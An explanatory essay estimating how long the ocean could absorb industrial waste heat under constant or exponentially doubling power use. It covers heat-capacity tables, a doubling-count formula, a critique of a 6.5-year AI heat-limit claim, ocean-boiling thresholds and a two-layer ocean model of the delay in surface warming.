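# Exponential Industrial Power Growth and the Thermal Inertia of the Ocean

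## How long would the ocean absorb today's waste heat?

Almost all the energy that industry uses ends up as waste heat. The world uses energy at a rate of about 20 terawatts (TW), or 20 trillion watts. The ocean is by far the largest store of heat near Earth's surface, and warming all of its water by 1 °C takes about 5.5 × 10²⁴ joules. Waste heat at 20 TW would take about 8,700 years to supply that much energy, assuming no heat escaped to space. Warming only the top 70 metres, which wind and waves keep stirred, by 1 °C would take about 160 years.

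Both figures assume that power use stays constant. Some researchers think that once machines can build more machines without human labour, industry and its power use could double every year or faster, which they call an industrial explosion. Estimating how such growth would change the planet's temperature starts with the ocean's heat capacity and the rate at which heat enters it now.

### Power, energy and heat

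A watt is a unit of power equal to one joule of energy per second, so at 20 TW the world uses 6.3 × 10²⁰ joules in a year. Energy statistics usually give such totals in exajoules (1 EJ = 10¹⁸ joules) and oceanographers prefer zettajoules (1 ZJ = 1,000 EJ), so the same total appears as 631 EJ or 0.63 ZJ. Per person, 20 TW is about 2.4 kilowatts, roughly the power of one electric kettle running continuously.

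The latest statistics fall on either side of 20 TW. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) reports that world energy supply passed 600 EJ in 2025, an average of 19 TW. Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA) put the same year's supply at 655 EJ, or 20.8 TW. The difference matters little here, since the 160-year figure becomes 167 years with the lower estimate and 153 with the higher.

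Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, treat it as basic physics that all the energy people use eventually becomes waste heat. A car's engine, for example, immediately turns most of the fuel's energy into heat in the exhaust and radiator. The rest moves the car, and the brakes, tyres and surrounding air then turn that motion into heat too. A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat inside the building.

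Energy statisticians often use "waste" more narrowly, to mean heat that escapes before the energy has done anything useful. The foreword to the Energy Institute's review puts the wasted share of world energy supply at two-thirds, and Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source* gives about the same fraction for the losses in burning fossil fuels. The other third becomes heat after it is used. Only a few per cent of a year's energy stays stored for long, mostly as chemical energy in new steel and plastic, and even that becomes heat when the steel rusts or the plastic burns.

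More importantly, not all of the 20 TW is new heat. Solar and wind power redirect heat that was already arriving from the Sun, while fossil and nuclear fuels add heat that would otherwise have stayed in the fuel (Zhu and Zhu, 2026, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*). Fossil fuels made up 86% of world energy supply in 2025, so at least 17 TW is new heat. Treating all 20 TW as new somewhat overstates the human contribution and makes the times below slightly too short.

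Sunlight supplies far more energy than human activity does. Nachtrieb and Smith put the sunlight that reaches Earth at 5.47 million EJ a year. The planet reflects 30% of it and absorbs the rest, about 122,000 TW, or 240 watts per square metre (W/m²) of its surface. Human power use, spread over the same surface, comes to 0.04 W/m². Earth therefore absorbs as much energy from the Sun in about 86 minutes as humans use in a year. Earth also radiates energy to space as infrared, which keeps it from heating up without limit. Its temperature holds steady when it radiates as much energy as it absorbs. Any imbalance makes the planet gain or lose heat, mostly in the ocean.

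### How much heat the ocean can hold

The heat capacity of a body of water is the energy it takes to warm that water by one kelvin. For a layer of the ocean it is the product of four numbers:

heat capacity = area × depth × density × specific heat

The ocean covers 3.6 × 10¹⁴ square metres, about 71% of the planet's surface. A cubic metre of seawater has a mass of about 1,025 kilograms. Its specific heat, the energy that warms one kilogram by one kelvin, is about 3,990 joules. Warming a cubic metre by one kelvin therefore takes about 4.1 million joules.

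The stirred upper part of the ocean is called the mixed layer. Its depth varies with place and season, and 70 metres is a fair average. Its heat capacity is then

3.6 × 10¹⁴ m² × 70 m × 4.1 × 10⁶ J/m³ per K ≈ 1.0 × 10²³ joules per kelvin.

A layer ten times as deep holds about 1.0 × 10²⁴ joules per kelvin, allowing for seas shallower than 700 metres. The whole ocean, which averages about 3,700 metres deep, holds 5.5 × 10²⁴ joules per kelvin. Dividing each capacity by the 6.3 × 10²⁰ joules the world uses each year gives the number of years needed for one kelvin of warming.

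| Reservoir | Assumptions | Energy | Time at 20 TW, no heat lost to space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atmosphere, warmed by 1 K | 5.15 × 10¹⁸ kg of air, 1,004 J/kg per K | 5.2 × 10²¹ J | 8 years |
| Mixed layer, warmed by 1 K | 70 m deep | 1.0 × 10²³ J | 160 years |
| Top 700 m of ocean, warmed by 1 K | Small deduction for shallow seas | 1.0 × 10²⁴ J | 1,600 years |
| Whole ocean, warmed by 1 K | 3,700 m deep on average | 5.5 × 10²⁴ J | 8,700 years |
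| Greenland and Antarctic ice sheets, melted | 2.75 × 10¹⁹ kg of ice, 334,000 J/kg | 9.2 × 10²⁴ J | 14,600 years |

The whole atmosphere has the same heat capacity as the top 3.5 metres of the sea, so if it alone absorbed today's waste heat, it would warm by 1 K in eight years. Ice absorbs heat as it melts without rising in temperature. Melting both ice sheets would take as much energy as warming the whole ocean by about 1.7 K, or more if one includes the energy needed to bring the ice to its melting point. Very little of that capacity is available quickly, because the heat has to reach the ice first.

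Whether the ocean could absorb today's waste heat "for centuries" depends on the depth of water considered and the amount of warming allowed. At today's rate, waste heat would warm the mixed layer by 0.3 K in 48 years and by 2 K in about 320 years. Warming the whole ocean by 2 K would take more than 17,000 years.

The choice of depth is partly constrained by how fast heat moves down. The deep ocean turns over in roughly a thousand years, so over 8,700 years heat could spread through nearly all the water, and the whole-ocean figure is self-consistent at today's power. The 160-year figure for the mixed layer is less so, because in that time much of the heat would pass into the water below and the surface would warm more slowly than calculated. These times measure only heat storage and are not forecasts. A warmer surface radiates more to space, so constant heating at 20 TW would stop raising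 the temperature long before it rose a full kelvin.

### Heat the ocean already takes up

Greenhouse gases heat the ocean much faster than waste heat does. They trap some of the infrared radiation that Earth would otherwise send to space, so the planet now takes in more energy than it gives off. Carbon Brief's *How a record-high ‘energy imbalance’ is driving global warming* describes this energy imbalance as a direct measure of how far people are disrupting the climate.

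Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, estimate that Earth's energy imbalance averaged 1.12 W/m² for 2013–2025. Over the whole planet, that is about 570 TW, or 29 times all human power use. Their 90% confidence range is 0.78 to 1.46 W/m², or 20 to 37 times human power use. The margin of error on either side is almost nine times human power use, so nobody could distinguish waste heat in the measurement.

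The imbalance has also grown. Forster and colleagues find that it averaged 0.40 W/m² in 1976–1995 and 1.04 W/m² in 2006–2025. They cite ocean measurements that show an increase of 0.30 W/m² per decade since 2001. At that rate, the imbalance grows by the equivalent of all present human power use about every 16 months.

Between 1971 and 2018 the ocean took up about 91% of this excess heat, as the table of reservoirs would suggest, while land took up 5%, ice 3% and the atmosphere 1%. Oceanographers calculate the ocean's share from temperatures measured at many depths, largely by robotic floats that sink to 2,000 metres and rise again. Pan, Cheng and colleagues found in *Ocean Heat Content Sets Another Record in 2025* that the top 2,000 metres held 23 ZJ more heat in 2025 than in 2024, give or take 8 ZJ. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' *New Study Reveals 2025 Sets New Ocean Heat Content Record*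 (2026) equates that increase to about 37 years of world energy use at the 2023 level.

Even such a large gain raises the average temperature of those 2,000 metres by less than 0.01 K. The sea surface was 0.12 °C cooler in 2025 than in 2024, even though the ocean gained heat, because conditions were shifting toward La Niña, the cool phase of a natural cycle in the tropical Pacific.

A single year's gain is also noisy, and longer averages are lower. According to *State of the Global Climate 2025* (2026), the yearly report of the WMO, the United Nations' weather agency, the ocean has absorbed heat equal to about 18 times annual human energy use each year for the past two decades. Taking 91% of Forster and colleagues' average for 2006–2025 gives about 24 times the 20 TW baseline, with a range from 19 to 29. The WMO figure is just below that range. By both estimates, greenhouse heating is more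 than ten times as large as waste heat.

The carbon dioxide from burning fuel heats the planet much more than the fire itself does, because the fire releases its heat only once. The carbon dioxide traps some of Earth's infrared for as long as it stays in the air, and a large part of it stays for centuries.

### The claim of a 6.5-year limit

Zhu and Zhu (April 2026) argue in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* that human heat will cross a critical ecological threshold in less than 6.5 years, a much shorter time than any in the table. They also argue that the heat from artificial intelligence (AI) should count as a tenth "planetary boundary", alongside the nine environmental limits that earth scientists already use. If the 6.5-year claim were about waste heat, it would contradict the calculations above.

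The calculation has three steps. Zhu and Zhu take the world to be 0.3 °C short of 1.5 °C of warming, the level they treat as critical. They multiply that gap by an effective heat capacity for the climate of 4.76 × 10²³ joules per degree, which leaves a budget of 1.42 × 10²³ joules. They then divide the budget by the yearly inflow of heat. For this they use an energy imbalance of 1.36 W/m², or 2.19 × 10²² joules a year:

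1.42 × 10²³ J ÷ 2.19 × 10²² J per year ≈ 6.5 years.

The arithmetic is correct, but Zhu and Zhu misidentify the inflow. They call it "un-emitted waste heat", and a later equation in the paper treats the whole imbalance as human waste heat, plus heat from AI, minus whatever waste AI eliminates. An inflow of 2.19 × 10²² joules a year is 694 TW. For that to be waste heat, people would have to use 35 times as much energy as they do.

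| Flow | W/m² | TW | Multiple of human power use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absorbed sunlight | 240 | 122,000 | 6,100 |
| Imbalance that Zhu and Zhu use | 1.36 | 694 | 35 |
| Imbalance for 2013–2025, Forster and colleagues | 1.12 | 570 | 29 |
| All human power use | 0.04 | 20 | 1 |
| World electricity | 0.007 | 3.5 | 0.17 |
| Data centres | 0.0001 | 0.05 | 0.003 |

Waste heat therefore accounts for at most about 3% of the flow that fills the budget, and almost all the rest is greenhouse heating. Forster and colleagues estimate that human activity since 1750 has added a net forcing of 3.10 W/m², meaning the change it has made to Earth's energy flows before any warming in response. Waste heat, at 0.04 W/m², is just over 1% of that. If waste heat were the only inflow, the same budget of 1.42 × 10²³ joules would last about 225 years. Stopping all waste heat tomorrow while greenhouse heating stayed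 the same would extend the 6.5 years by about ten weeks.

AI's share is smaller still. Mongabay's *Ocean set alarming new temperature record in 2025* (2026) equates the year's 23 ZJ to 210 times the world's annual electricity generation, which puts generation at about 3.5 TW. Nachtrieb and Smith give AI 1.5% of world electricity in 2024, but that share seems to cover data centres of every kind, so it is probably too high for AI alone. It equals about 0.05 TW, or one part in 13,000 of the inflow in Zhu and Zhu's calculation. Including heat losses at power stations might double or triple the figure, but it would still be a very small fraction of the inflow.

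Zhu and Zhu concede much of this. They write that carbon emissions remain the main driver of the imbalance and that AI's heat is "currently a minor factor". This undercuts the headline, because a countdown based almost entirely on greenhouse heating provides almost no evidence about a limit on waste heat.

6.5 years may be too long for the threshold Zhu and Zhu chose. Forster and colleagues put human-caused warming at 1.37 °C in 2025, which leaves 0.13 °C, less than half the gap Zhu and Zhu assume. According to the journal's notice of that work, Earth System Science Data's *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026), warming will pass 1.5 °C in about four years. Zhu and Zhu's heat capacity is also open to question, because they describe the mixed layer as the main reservoir, yet 4.76 × 10²³ joules per degree corresponds to about 320 metres of seawater, more than four times the mixed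 layer's average depth. The figure is not unreasonable as a rough measure of how the climate has responded in recent decades, and may even be low. Dividing Forster and colleagues' imbalance by their warming rate of 0.27 °C per decade gives about 6.7 × 10²³ joules per degree.

If warming passed 1.5 °C, damage and risk would increase, but the ocean would go on absorbing heat as before. The 1.5 °C level comes from the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty whose parties agreed to pursue efforts to stay below it. Zhu and Zhu describe crossing it as the point where "the planetary heat capacity is exceeded", but heat capacity is a ratio of energy to warming and can't be exceeded in that sense.

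The paper also describes a faster scenario, in which unrestrained growth of AI uses up the budget in four to five years instead of 6.5. If greenhouse heating stayed the same, the extra heat would have to average 200 to 430 TW over that period, which is 10 to 20 times the world's current power use and thousands of times that of its data centres.

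## How many doublings of power use up the ocean's heat capacity?

If world power use doubled every year from today's 20 TW, waste heat would warm the ocean's mixed layer by 1 K in 6.8 years, compared with 160 years at constant power. Warming the whole ocean by 1 K would take 12.6 years instead of 8,700. These figures assume that no heat escapes to space, so the real times would be longer.

### Deriving the formula

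A buffer is the energy needed to warm a given part of the ocean by a given amount. A buffer that would last Y years at today's power P equals P × Y. Suppose instead that power grows smoothly, doubling every D years.

During the first D years, power rises from P to 2P. Its average is P ÷ 0.693, or about 1.44P, where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2. This is slightly below the midpoint of 1.5P because power is in the lower half of the range for longer than the upper half. The first doubling period therefore releases P × D ÷ 0.693 of heat.

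Each later period releases twice as much heat as the one before it. After n periods the total is

heat released = (P × D ÷ 0.693) × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹) = (P × D ÷ 0.693) × (2ⁿ − 1).

The buffer is full when this total equals P × Y. Today's power then cancels from both sides, leaving

2ⁿ = 1 + 0.693 × Y/D, or n = log₂(1 + 0.693 × Y/D).

The result, n, is the number of doublings, which need not be a whole number, and n × D is the calendar time they take. For the mixed layer, with power doubling every year, 0.693 × 160 + 1 is about 112. Six doublings multiply power by 64 and seven by 128, so n is about 6.8.

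The physicist Albert Bartlett worked out the same formula for coal and oil. *Forgotten Fundamentals of the Energy Crisis* (Bartlett, 1978) calls the result the "exponential expiration time" of a resource. His calculation assumes that use grows at a constant rate until the resource runs out, then drops abruptly to zero. But nothing forces industry to stop when the ocean's mixed layer has warmed by 1 K, and at yearly doubling the layer would warm by a second kelvin one year later.

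| Doubling time | Mixed layer, Y = 160 | Top 700 m, Y = 1,600 | Whole ocean, Y = 8,700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 160 years | 1,600 years | 8,700 years |
| 30 years | 2.2 doublings, 67 years | 5.2 doublings, 157 years | 7.7 doublings, 230 years |
| 1 year | 6.8 doublings, 6.8 years | 10.1 doublings, 10.1 years | 12.6 doublings, 12.6 years |
| 1 month | 10.4 doublings, 10.4 months | 13.7 doublings, 13.7 months | 16.1 doublings, 16.1 months |
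| 10 days | 12.0 doublings, 120 days | 15.3 doublings, 153 days | 17.7 doublings, 177 days |

*Time for waste heat to warm each reservoir by 1 K, starting from 20 TW, with no heat lost to space.*

The 30-year row is close to the pace of recent decades. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that world energy use grew by an average of 2.14% a year from 1964 to 2024, which means it doubled about every 32 years. The faster rows describe an industrial explosion, whose plausibility is a separate question. The whole-ocean column is an upper bound when growth is fast, because heat released at the surface takes centuries to reach the deepest water.

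The formula also gives the power that industry would have reached when the buffer filled, which is higher for the faster times in the table. If power doubled every year, it would reach about 2,200 TW for the mixed layer and 120,000 TW for the whole ocean, almost as much as all the sunlight that Earth absorbs. If it doubled every ten days, it would reach 4.4 million TW for the whole ocean, or 36 times absorbed sunlight.

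### More doublings, less time

Shortening the doubling time raises the number of doublings that the buffer can absorb, because each doubling period releases less heat. Halving the doubling time adds roughly one doubling. Faster growth still uses up the buffer sooner, because the periods shorten by more than their number increases. Going from yearly to ten-day doubling raises the count for the mixed layer from 6.8 to 12.0, but each period is 37 times shorter. The calendar time therefore falls from 6.8 years to four months, a factor of about 21.

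Nachtrieb and Smith say that the time to depletion is inversely proportional to the growth rate. This is exact for reaching a fixed level of power, such as the total sunlight reaching Earth, because that level is the same number of doublings away at any growth rate. It is only approximate for using up a store of energy, because the growth rate also appears inside the logarithm in their equation for fuel reserves. With a one-year doubling time, the mixed layer's heat capacity lasts 6.8 years. With a ten-day doubling time, strict proportionality would reduce that to 68 days, but the formula gives 120.

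Ten times as much water adds only about 3.3 doublings, because 2^3.3 is about 10. If power doubles every year, the top 700 metres last 3.3 years longer than the mixed layer, while at constant power they would last more than 1,400 years longer. The gain is slightly smaller when the buffer fills after only a few doublings, as in the 30-year row.

Bartlett illustrates this with bacteria that double every minute and fill a bottle at noon. At 11:59 they find three empty bottles, and all four bottles are full by 12:02. Fuel reserves are a more extreme example. Deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen found in seawater, could fuel fusion reactors. Nachtrieb and Smith estimate that the deuterium in seawater holds more than twenty million times as much energy as all coal, oil, gas and uranium resources combined. If energy use doubled every year, the deuterium would last about 25 years longer than those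 fuels.

### Half the heat comes in the last doubling

The heat released in any doubling period slightly exceeds the heat released in all earlier periods since growth began. This follows from the sum in the derivation, since 8 is one more than 1 + 2 + 4. Bartlett illustrates this with the legend of a chessboard that holds one grain of wheat on its first square and twice as many on each square after. Every square holds one grain more than all the earlier squares together. He also cites President Carter's 1977 remark that the world had used more oil in each of the 1950s and 1960s than in all previous history. Oil use was growing by about 7% a year, which doubles it every decade.

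For waste heat, the rule is exact only for heat released since the growth started. People used about 37 ZJ of energy between the end of the last ice age and about 2020, equal to 58 years of use at today's rate. If power began doubling every year now, the final year before the mixed layer had warmed by 1 K would account for about half the heat released during the growth period, but only 37% of all the heat people had ever released. By the time the whole-ocean buffer was full, the heat released before the growth started would be a negligible part of the total, so the final year's share of all the heat ever released would be almost exactly half.

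Most of the warming therefore comes late. With yearly doubling, waste heat would warm the mixed layer by 0.009 K in the first year and 0.06 K in the first three years. Halfway through the 6.8 years, the total would still be below 0.09 K, which is less than the change in sea-surface temperature between 2024 and 2025. It would reach 0.28 K after five years, 0.57 K after six and 1.1 K after seven. Anyone monitoring only sea temperature would have little warning, but power use would already have grown eightfold after three years.

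### Changing the assumptions

The inputs are uncertain, but the number of doublings depends on them logarithmically, which reduces the effect of most errors. Halving or doubling an input changes the result by about one doubling.

| Mixed layer, warmed by 1 K | Doubling every year | Doubling every 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: 20 TW, 70 m deep | 6.8 years | 120 days |
| Growth starts from 17 TW | 7.0 years | 122 days |
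| Growth starts from 0.05 TW | 15.3 years | 206 days |
| Mixed layer 35 m deep | 5.8 years | 110 days |
| Mixed layer 140 m deep | 7.8 years | 130 days |
| Ten times less heat per unit of output | 10.1 years | 153 days |

If power doubles every year, counting only the 17 TW from fossil fuels adds less than three months to the answer. Using a different published estimate of world energy supply changes it by about three weeks either way.

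A much larger uncertainty is which part of the economy grows. In the baseline, the whole world's power use doubles together, but an industrial explosion might start in a small sector while the rest of the economy continued as before. The 0.05 TW row starts from the power use of today's data centres and holds the rest of the economy constant at about 20 TW. Because the growing sector starts 400 times smaller than today's world power use, it would need 8.6 doublings just to match it. That more than doubles the calendar time if the sector's power use doubles every year, and adds 86 days if it doubles every ten days.

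Balbi and Lingam (2025), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, reach a similar conclusion about planets whose inhabitants use more energy every year. They find that the time until a planet becomes uninhabitable depends only weakly on the starting power, and that releasing ten times less heat would change their results by a "modest degree". At 1% annual growth, the lowest rate they plot, a tenfold cut delays uninhabitability by about 230 years, compared with a lifetime they put below 1,000 years. If power doubles every year, the delay is 3.3 years.

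Such a cut would mean that industry made the same goods with a tenth of the energy. *Waste-Heat and Economic Growth in the Very Long Run* (Curtis and Lugauer, 2025) uses an improvement of 0.4% a year in its main simulation, based on how much faster output grew than energy use from 1970 to 2022. At that rate, a tenfold cut would take about 580 years. Even at 2% a year it would take 116 years, and if power use doubled every year, the growth would cancel the gain in just over three years.

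Continuous improvement could do more than a single cut because it would lengthen the doubling time of waste heat. In Curtis and Lugauer's model, waste heat does no economic damage if heat-saving technology improves faster than general productivity. If output doubled every year, energy use per unit of output would have to halve every year to meet that condition. Their improvement rate of 0.4% a year would lengthen the doubling time by about two days.

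### Boiling the ocean

Boiling the whole ocean away would take about 3.6 × 10²⁷ joules, far more than warming it by 1 K. Seawater averages about 4 °C, so heating all of it to 100 °C requires 96 × 5.5 × 10²⁴, or 5.3 × 10²⁶ joules. Evaporating it requires another 3.1 × 10²⁷ joules, because the ocean has a mass of about 1.38 × 10²¹ kilograms and each kilogram needs 2.26 million joules to evaporate at normal pressure.

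Using up the ocean's heat capacity would take 5.7 million years of waste heat at today's power. If power doubled every year, it would take 22 doublings, or 22 years. If power doubled every ten days, it would take 27 doublings, or about nine months. The only natural events that release this much heat so quickly are collisions with very large asteroids. *Large Impacts onto the Early Earth* (Citron and Stewart, 2022) estimates from simulations that vaporizing the ocean would require an asteroid more than 700 kilometres across.

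The energy figure is approximate because steam from the entire ocean would press on the surface with about 260 times today's air pressure, and at that pressure water no longer boils in the ordinary sense. *Creation and Evolution of Impact-generated Reduced Atmospheres of Early Earth* (2020) also counts the energy needed to heat the steam by about 1,500 K, close to the temperature at which rock starts to vaporize. This brings the total for the water to 8 × 10²⁷ joules, more than twice the energy of boiling alone. If industrial power doubled every year, industry would release the difference in about 14 more months.

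When the last of the ocean evaporated, industry would be using 79 million TW, about 650 times the sunlight Earth absorbs, or 155,000 W/m² over its whole surface. Because radiation rises with the fourth power of temperature, the layer that radiated to space would have to reach nearly 1,300 K (about 1,000 °C) to balance this heat. Heat capacity determines only how long Earth takes to approach that temperature, so a calculation that ignores radiation can't give a final temperature.

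An estimate of the time needed to boil the ocean can still be fair if it ignores heat loss to space. A sea surface at 100 °C with nothing above it would radiate about 1,100 W/m², less than 1% of the heat arriving at the end of that time. Under a thick layer of steam, Earth would lose even less, because water vapour absorbs infrared so strongly that only the high, cool part of the atmosphere radiates to space. The temperature of that part hardly changes as the surface gets hotter. Planetary scientists call the result a runaway greenhouse. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* (2026) cites a limit of about 282 W/m² on the radiation that can escape. *Absence of a Runaway Greenhouse Limit on Lava Planets* (2025) gives two other estimates, 276 and 293 W/m², which both hold until the surface reaches 1,750 K or more. *Beyond runaway* (2021) explains that the surface can therefore keep heating after the oceans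 have gone.

*Creation and Evolution of Impact-generated Reduced Atmospheres of Early Earth* puts the net heat loss from a steam atmosphere on the young Earth at about 150 W/m². Over all 22 years, a loss at that rate would equal only 1.5% of the energy needed to boil the ocean. These models deal with heat flows of hundreds of watts per square metre, so they may not describe an atmosphere heated from below at 155,000 W/m². The comparison with a bare sea surface at 100 °C does not depend on these models.

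Radiation matters most at much lower power, where it determines whether the ocean boils at all. Absorbed sunlight already takes up 240 W/m² of what Earth can radiate, so a limit of 282 W/m² leaves about 42 W/m², or 21,000 TW, for waste heat. This is roughly 1,000 times today's power, or ten doublings. If power stopped growing below that level, a hotter Earth could radiate the extra heat and keep its ocean, but above it the surface would keep heating until it was hot enough to melt rock. *The Tidal Venus Phenomenon* describes a natural equivalent, in which a planet receives too little starlight to cross the limit but is pushed over it by the internal heat produced when gravity repeatedly stretches and squeezes it.

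Based on the published limits, the threshold is between about 18,000 and 27,000 TW, or 9.8 to 10.4 doublings. This assumes that Earth would still absorb 240 W/m² of sunlight, but changes in cloud and water vapour could raise or lower the threshold.

The surface would need to warm by only about 0.04 K to radiate away all the waste heat from today's power use, so a constant 20 TW would never boil the ocean, even after 5.7 million years.

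## How far does the ocean delay surface warming?

If world power use doubled every 30 years, the ocean would delay the resulting surface warming by about 22 years. The delay would be 2.6 years if power use doubled every year and 74 days if it doubled every ten days. Faster growth shortens the delay, but power use doubles more times during it, so industry would be using far more power by the time the surface warmed.

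These delays are relative to an imaginary Earth whose ocean stores no heat, so the surface warms as soon as heat arrives. Most published estimates of waste-heat warming make this assumption. The formula in the previous section assumes instead that the ocean stores all the heat and none escapes to space. On the real Earth, the ocean would store some of the heat and the rest would escape, in proportions that depend on how fast power grows.

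### Estimates that leave out the ocean

An equilibrium calculation gives the temperature at which Earth would radiate heat as fast as it received it. Radiation rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so temperature rises with the fourth root of the heat received:

new temperature = present temperature × (1 + waste heat ÷ absorbed sunlight)^(1/4)

Balbi and Lingam derive this formula from the energy balance at the surface. They assume that the atmosphere always lets through the same fraction of the surface's infrared radiation. This fraction cancels out, so the formula needs no figure for the greenhouse effect.

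The surface now averages 288 K, or 15 °C. Heating it to the boiling point of water, 373 K, would multiply its temperature by 1.295 and the heat radiated by 1.295⁴, or 2.81. Waste heat would have to equal 1.81 times absorbed sunlight, about 221,000 TW or 435 W/m². Power use would reach that level after 13.4 doublings from today's 20 TW.

The physicist Tom Murphy published the best-known version of this calculation in *Nature Physics* in 2022. The economist Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, restates it with a starting power of 18 TW and growth of 2.3% a year. After 400 years, power use reaches about 160,500 TW and the surface temperature reaches 83 °C, rising to 100 °C after about 414 years. Murphy did not mean this as a forecast. In an earlier work that Naudé quotes, he expects other practical problems to end growth before it reaches such limits.

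Nachtrieb and Smith call the same threshold the "Kelvin limit". They find that energy use would reach it in 1,000 years if it grew at 1% a year, and in 67 years at 15%. Both figures come from dividing a constant, 10.0, by the growth rate. That constant implies a starting temperature of about 255 K, the temperature at which Earth would radiate 240 W/m² without a greenhouse effect. But they define the limit by surface temperature, and starting from the surface's actual 288 K gives a constant of 9.3, which shortens the times to about 930 and 62 years.

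A blog post, *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), describes the 67 years as an upper bound, because Earth would become uninhabitable for people long before its surface reached 100 °C. Nachtrieb and Smith start from the whole world's energy use, 633 EJ a year, and assume that all of it grows at the 15% a year they report for AI's electricity use. The post wrongly gives the starting demand as that of data centres alone. Starting from the 0.05 TW that data centres use would add 8.6 doublings, or about 40 years.

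Balbi and Lingam use two thresholds below boiling. They cite ecological models in which rapid warming of about 6 K could collapse global biodiversity. Their other threshold is warming of 42 K, to about 330 K, where a "moist greenhouse" begins. Large amounts of water vapour then reach the upper atmosphere, and over geological time the planet can lose its water to space. They conclude that growth of around 1% a year would end habitable conditions within about 1,000 years.

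They count those years from the start of exponential growth. For Earth, they put that start around 1800, when people used about 0.7 TW. From there, at exactly 1% growth a year, the formula gives about 960 years to reach 6 K of warming and 1,180 to reach 42 K. From today's 20 TW, it gives about 630 and 840 years.

Even ignoring the ocean's heat uptake, the fourth-root formula overstates how much extra heat escapes to space as the planet warms. It implies 3.3 W/m² for each kelvin of warming, but the feedback parameter in climate models is only about 1.1 W/m² per kelvin, mainly because warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more infrared. A small amount of waste heat would therefore eventually cause about three times as much warming as the formula gives, and any small warming would arrive 1.6 doublings sooner. Balbi and Lingam acknowledge that their formula probably underestimates the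 warming for this kind of reason.

"Exponential Industrial Power Growth and the Thermal Inertia of the Ocean" compares its warming formula with a climate simulation of waste heat in the United States and western Europe. For 1.2 W/m² of heat, the formula gives 0.36 K of warming and the simulation gives 0.44 to 0.54 K. The agreement is reasonable, but winds carry heat out of a warm region, so the same heating per square metre over the whole planet would cause more warming.

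### A model with two layers of water

Including the ocean requires knowing how quickly it takes up heat. Held, Winton and colleagues (2010) studied this in *Probing the Fast and Slow Components of Global Warming* by suddenly returning the greenhouse gases in a detailed climate model to their preindustrial level. Most of the warming came from the upper ocean and faded with an e-folding time of less than five years (the time it takes to shrink by a factor of about 2.718). The rest came from the deep ocean and lasted much longer.

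Two layers of water are enough to reproduce this behaviour. The upper layer receives the heat, radiates some of it to space and passes some down to the lower layer. In symbols,

C × dT/dt = F − λT − γ(T − T_d)

C_d × dT_d/dt = γ(T − T_d)

Here F is the added heat in W/m², T is the surface warming and T_d is the deep-layer warming. C and C_d are the heat capacities of the two layers. The feedback parameter λ is the extra heat lost to space per kelvin of surface warming, and the exchange coefficient γ is the heat that passes downward per kelvin of difference between T and T_d.

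Geoffroy, Saint-Martin and colleagues (2013), in *Transient Climate Response in a Two-Layer Energy-Balance Model. Part I*, solved these equations for a sudden and a steady increase in heating and fitted the parameters to a set of detailed climate models. *Recent global temperature surge amplified by record-low planetary albedo* (2024) lists the averages of those fits, excluding one outlier.

| Parameter | Average fit | Equivalent |
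|---|---|---|
| Feedback parameter, λ | 1.13 W/m² per K | Close to the 1.1 used here |
| Exchange coefficient, γ | 0.74 W/m² per K | |
| Upper heat capacity, C | 7.3 watt-years/m² per K | 1.2 × 10²³ J/K, or 80 m of seawater |
| Deep heat capacity, C_d | 91 watt-years/m² per K | 1.5 × 10²⁴ J/K, or 1,000 m of seawater |

The upper layer is slightly larger than the 70-metre mixed layer of the earlier calculations, partly because it includes the air and the land surface. With these values, the upper layer's e-folding time is C ÷ (λ + γ), or about 3.9 years, which agrees with the fast response that Held and colleagues found.

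The deep layer has only about a quarter of the whole ocean's heat capacity. Chtirkova (2026), in *Analytical insights into the transient climate response*, suggests this is because the simulations used for such fits last about 150 years, which is too short for heat to reach the ocean floor. The fits may therefore underestimate the depth of water that would eventually absorb heat. The missing water doesn't affect the delay in surface warming when growth lasts only years or months.

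### The delay when power doubles

Suppose that the heating grows exponentially with an e-folding time τ. This is the doubling time divided by 0.693, so yearly doubling gives a τ of 1.44 years. After a short initial adjustment, both layers warm at the same exponential rate as the heating, and dT/dt becomes simply T/τ. The equation for the deep layer then gives

T_d = T × γ ÷ (γ + C_d/τ).

Putting this into the equation for the upper layer gives the surface warming:

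T = F ÷ (λ + C/τ + B), where B = γ × (C_d/τ) ÷ (γ + C_d/τ).

The three terms in the denominator correspond to heat radiated to space, heat stored in the upper layer and heat passed to the deep layer. With no ocean, only λ would remain and the surface would warm by F/λ. The ocean therefore reduces the warming at any given moment by a constant factor, (λ + C/τ + B) ÷ λ. Heating has to grow by that factor before the surface catches up with the equilibrium value, so

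delay in doublings = log₂[(λ + C/τ + B) ÷ λ].

For yearly doubling, C/τ is 5.06 and B is 0.73. Adding both to λ, which is 1.1, gives 6.89, or 6.3 times λ. Growing by that factor takes 2.6 doublings, or 2.6 years.

| Doubling time | Delay in doublings | Delay | Radiated to space | Stored in upper layer | Stored in deep layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 0.7 | 22 years | 61% | 9% | 30% |
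| 1 year | 2.6 | 2.6 years | 16% | 73% | 11% |
| 1 month | 5.8 | 5.8 months | 1.8% | 97% | 1.2% |
| 10 days | 7.4 | 74 days | 0.6% | 99% | 0.4% |

*Delay relative to an Earth whose ocean stores no heat, and where the waste heat goes. The feedback parameter is 1.1 W/m² per kelvin.*

Using exactly 1.0 × 10²³ joules per kelvin for the upper layer, as in the earlier sections, shortens the delay by at most about 0.2 doublings.

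The share of heat radiated to space also equals the surface warming so far divided by the equilibrium warming, which is the warming that the current heating would eventually cause. This fraction is 61% with 30-year doubling and 0.6% with ten-day doubling. For comparison, Chtirkova finds that in climate models with steadily rising greenhouse heating, the surface warms on average at 67% of the equilibrium rate.

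At Murphy's growth rate of 2.3% a year, which doubles power about every 30 years, the ocean delays surface warming by roughly 22 years, which is short compared with his 400 years. At Balbi and Lingam's 1% a year, the delay is about 36 years. Leaving out the ocean is a fair simplification at these growth rates.

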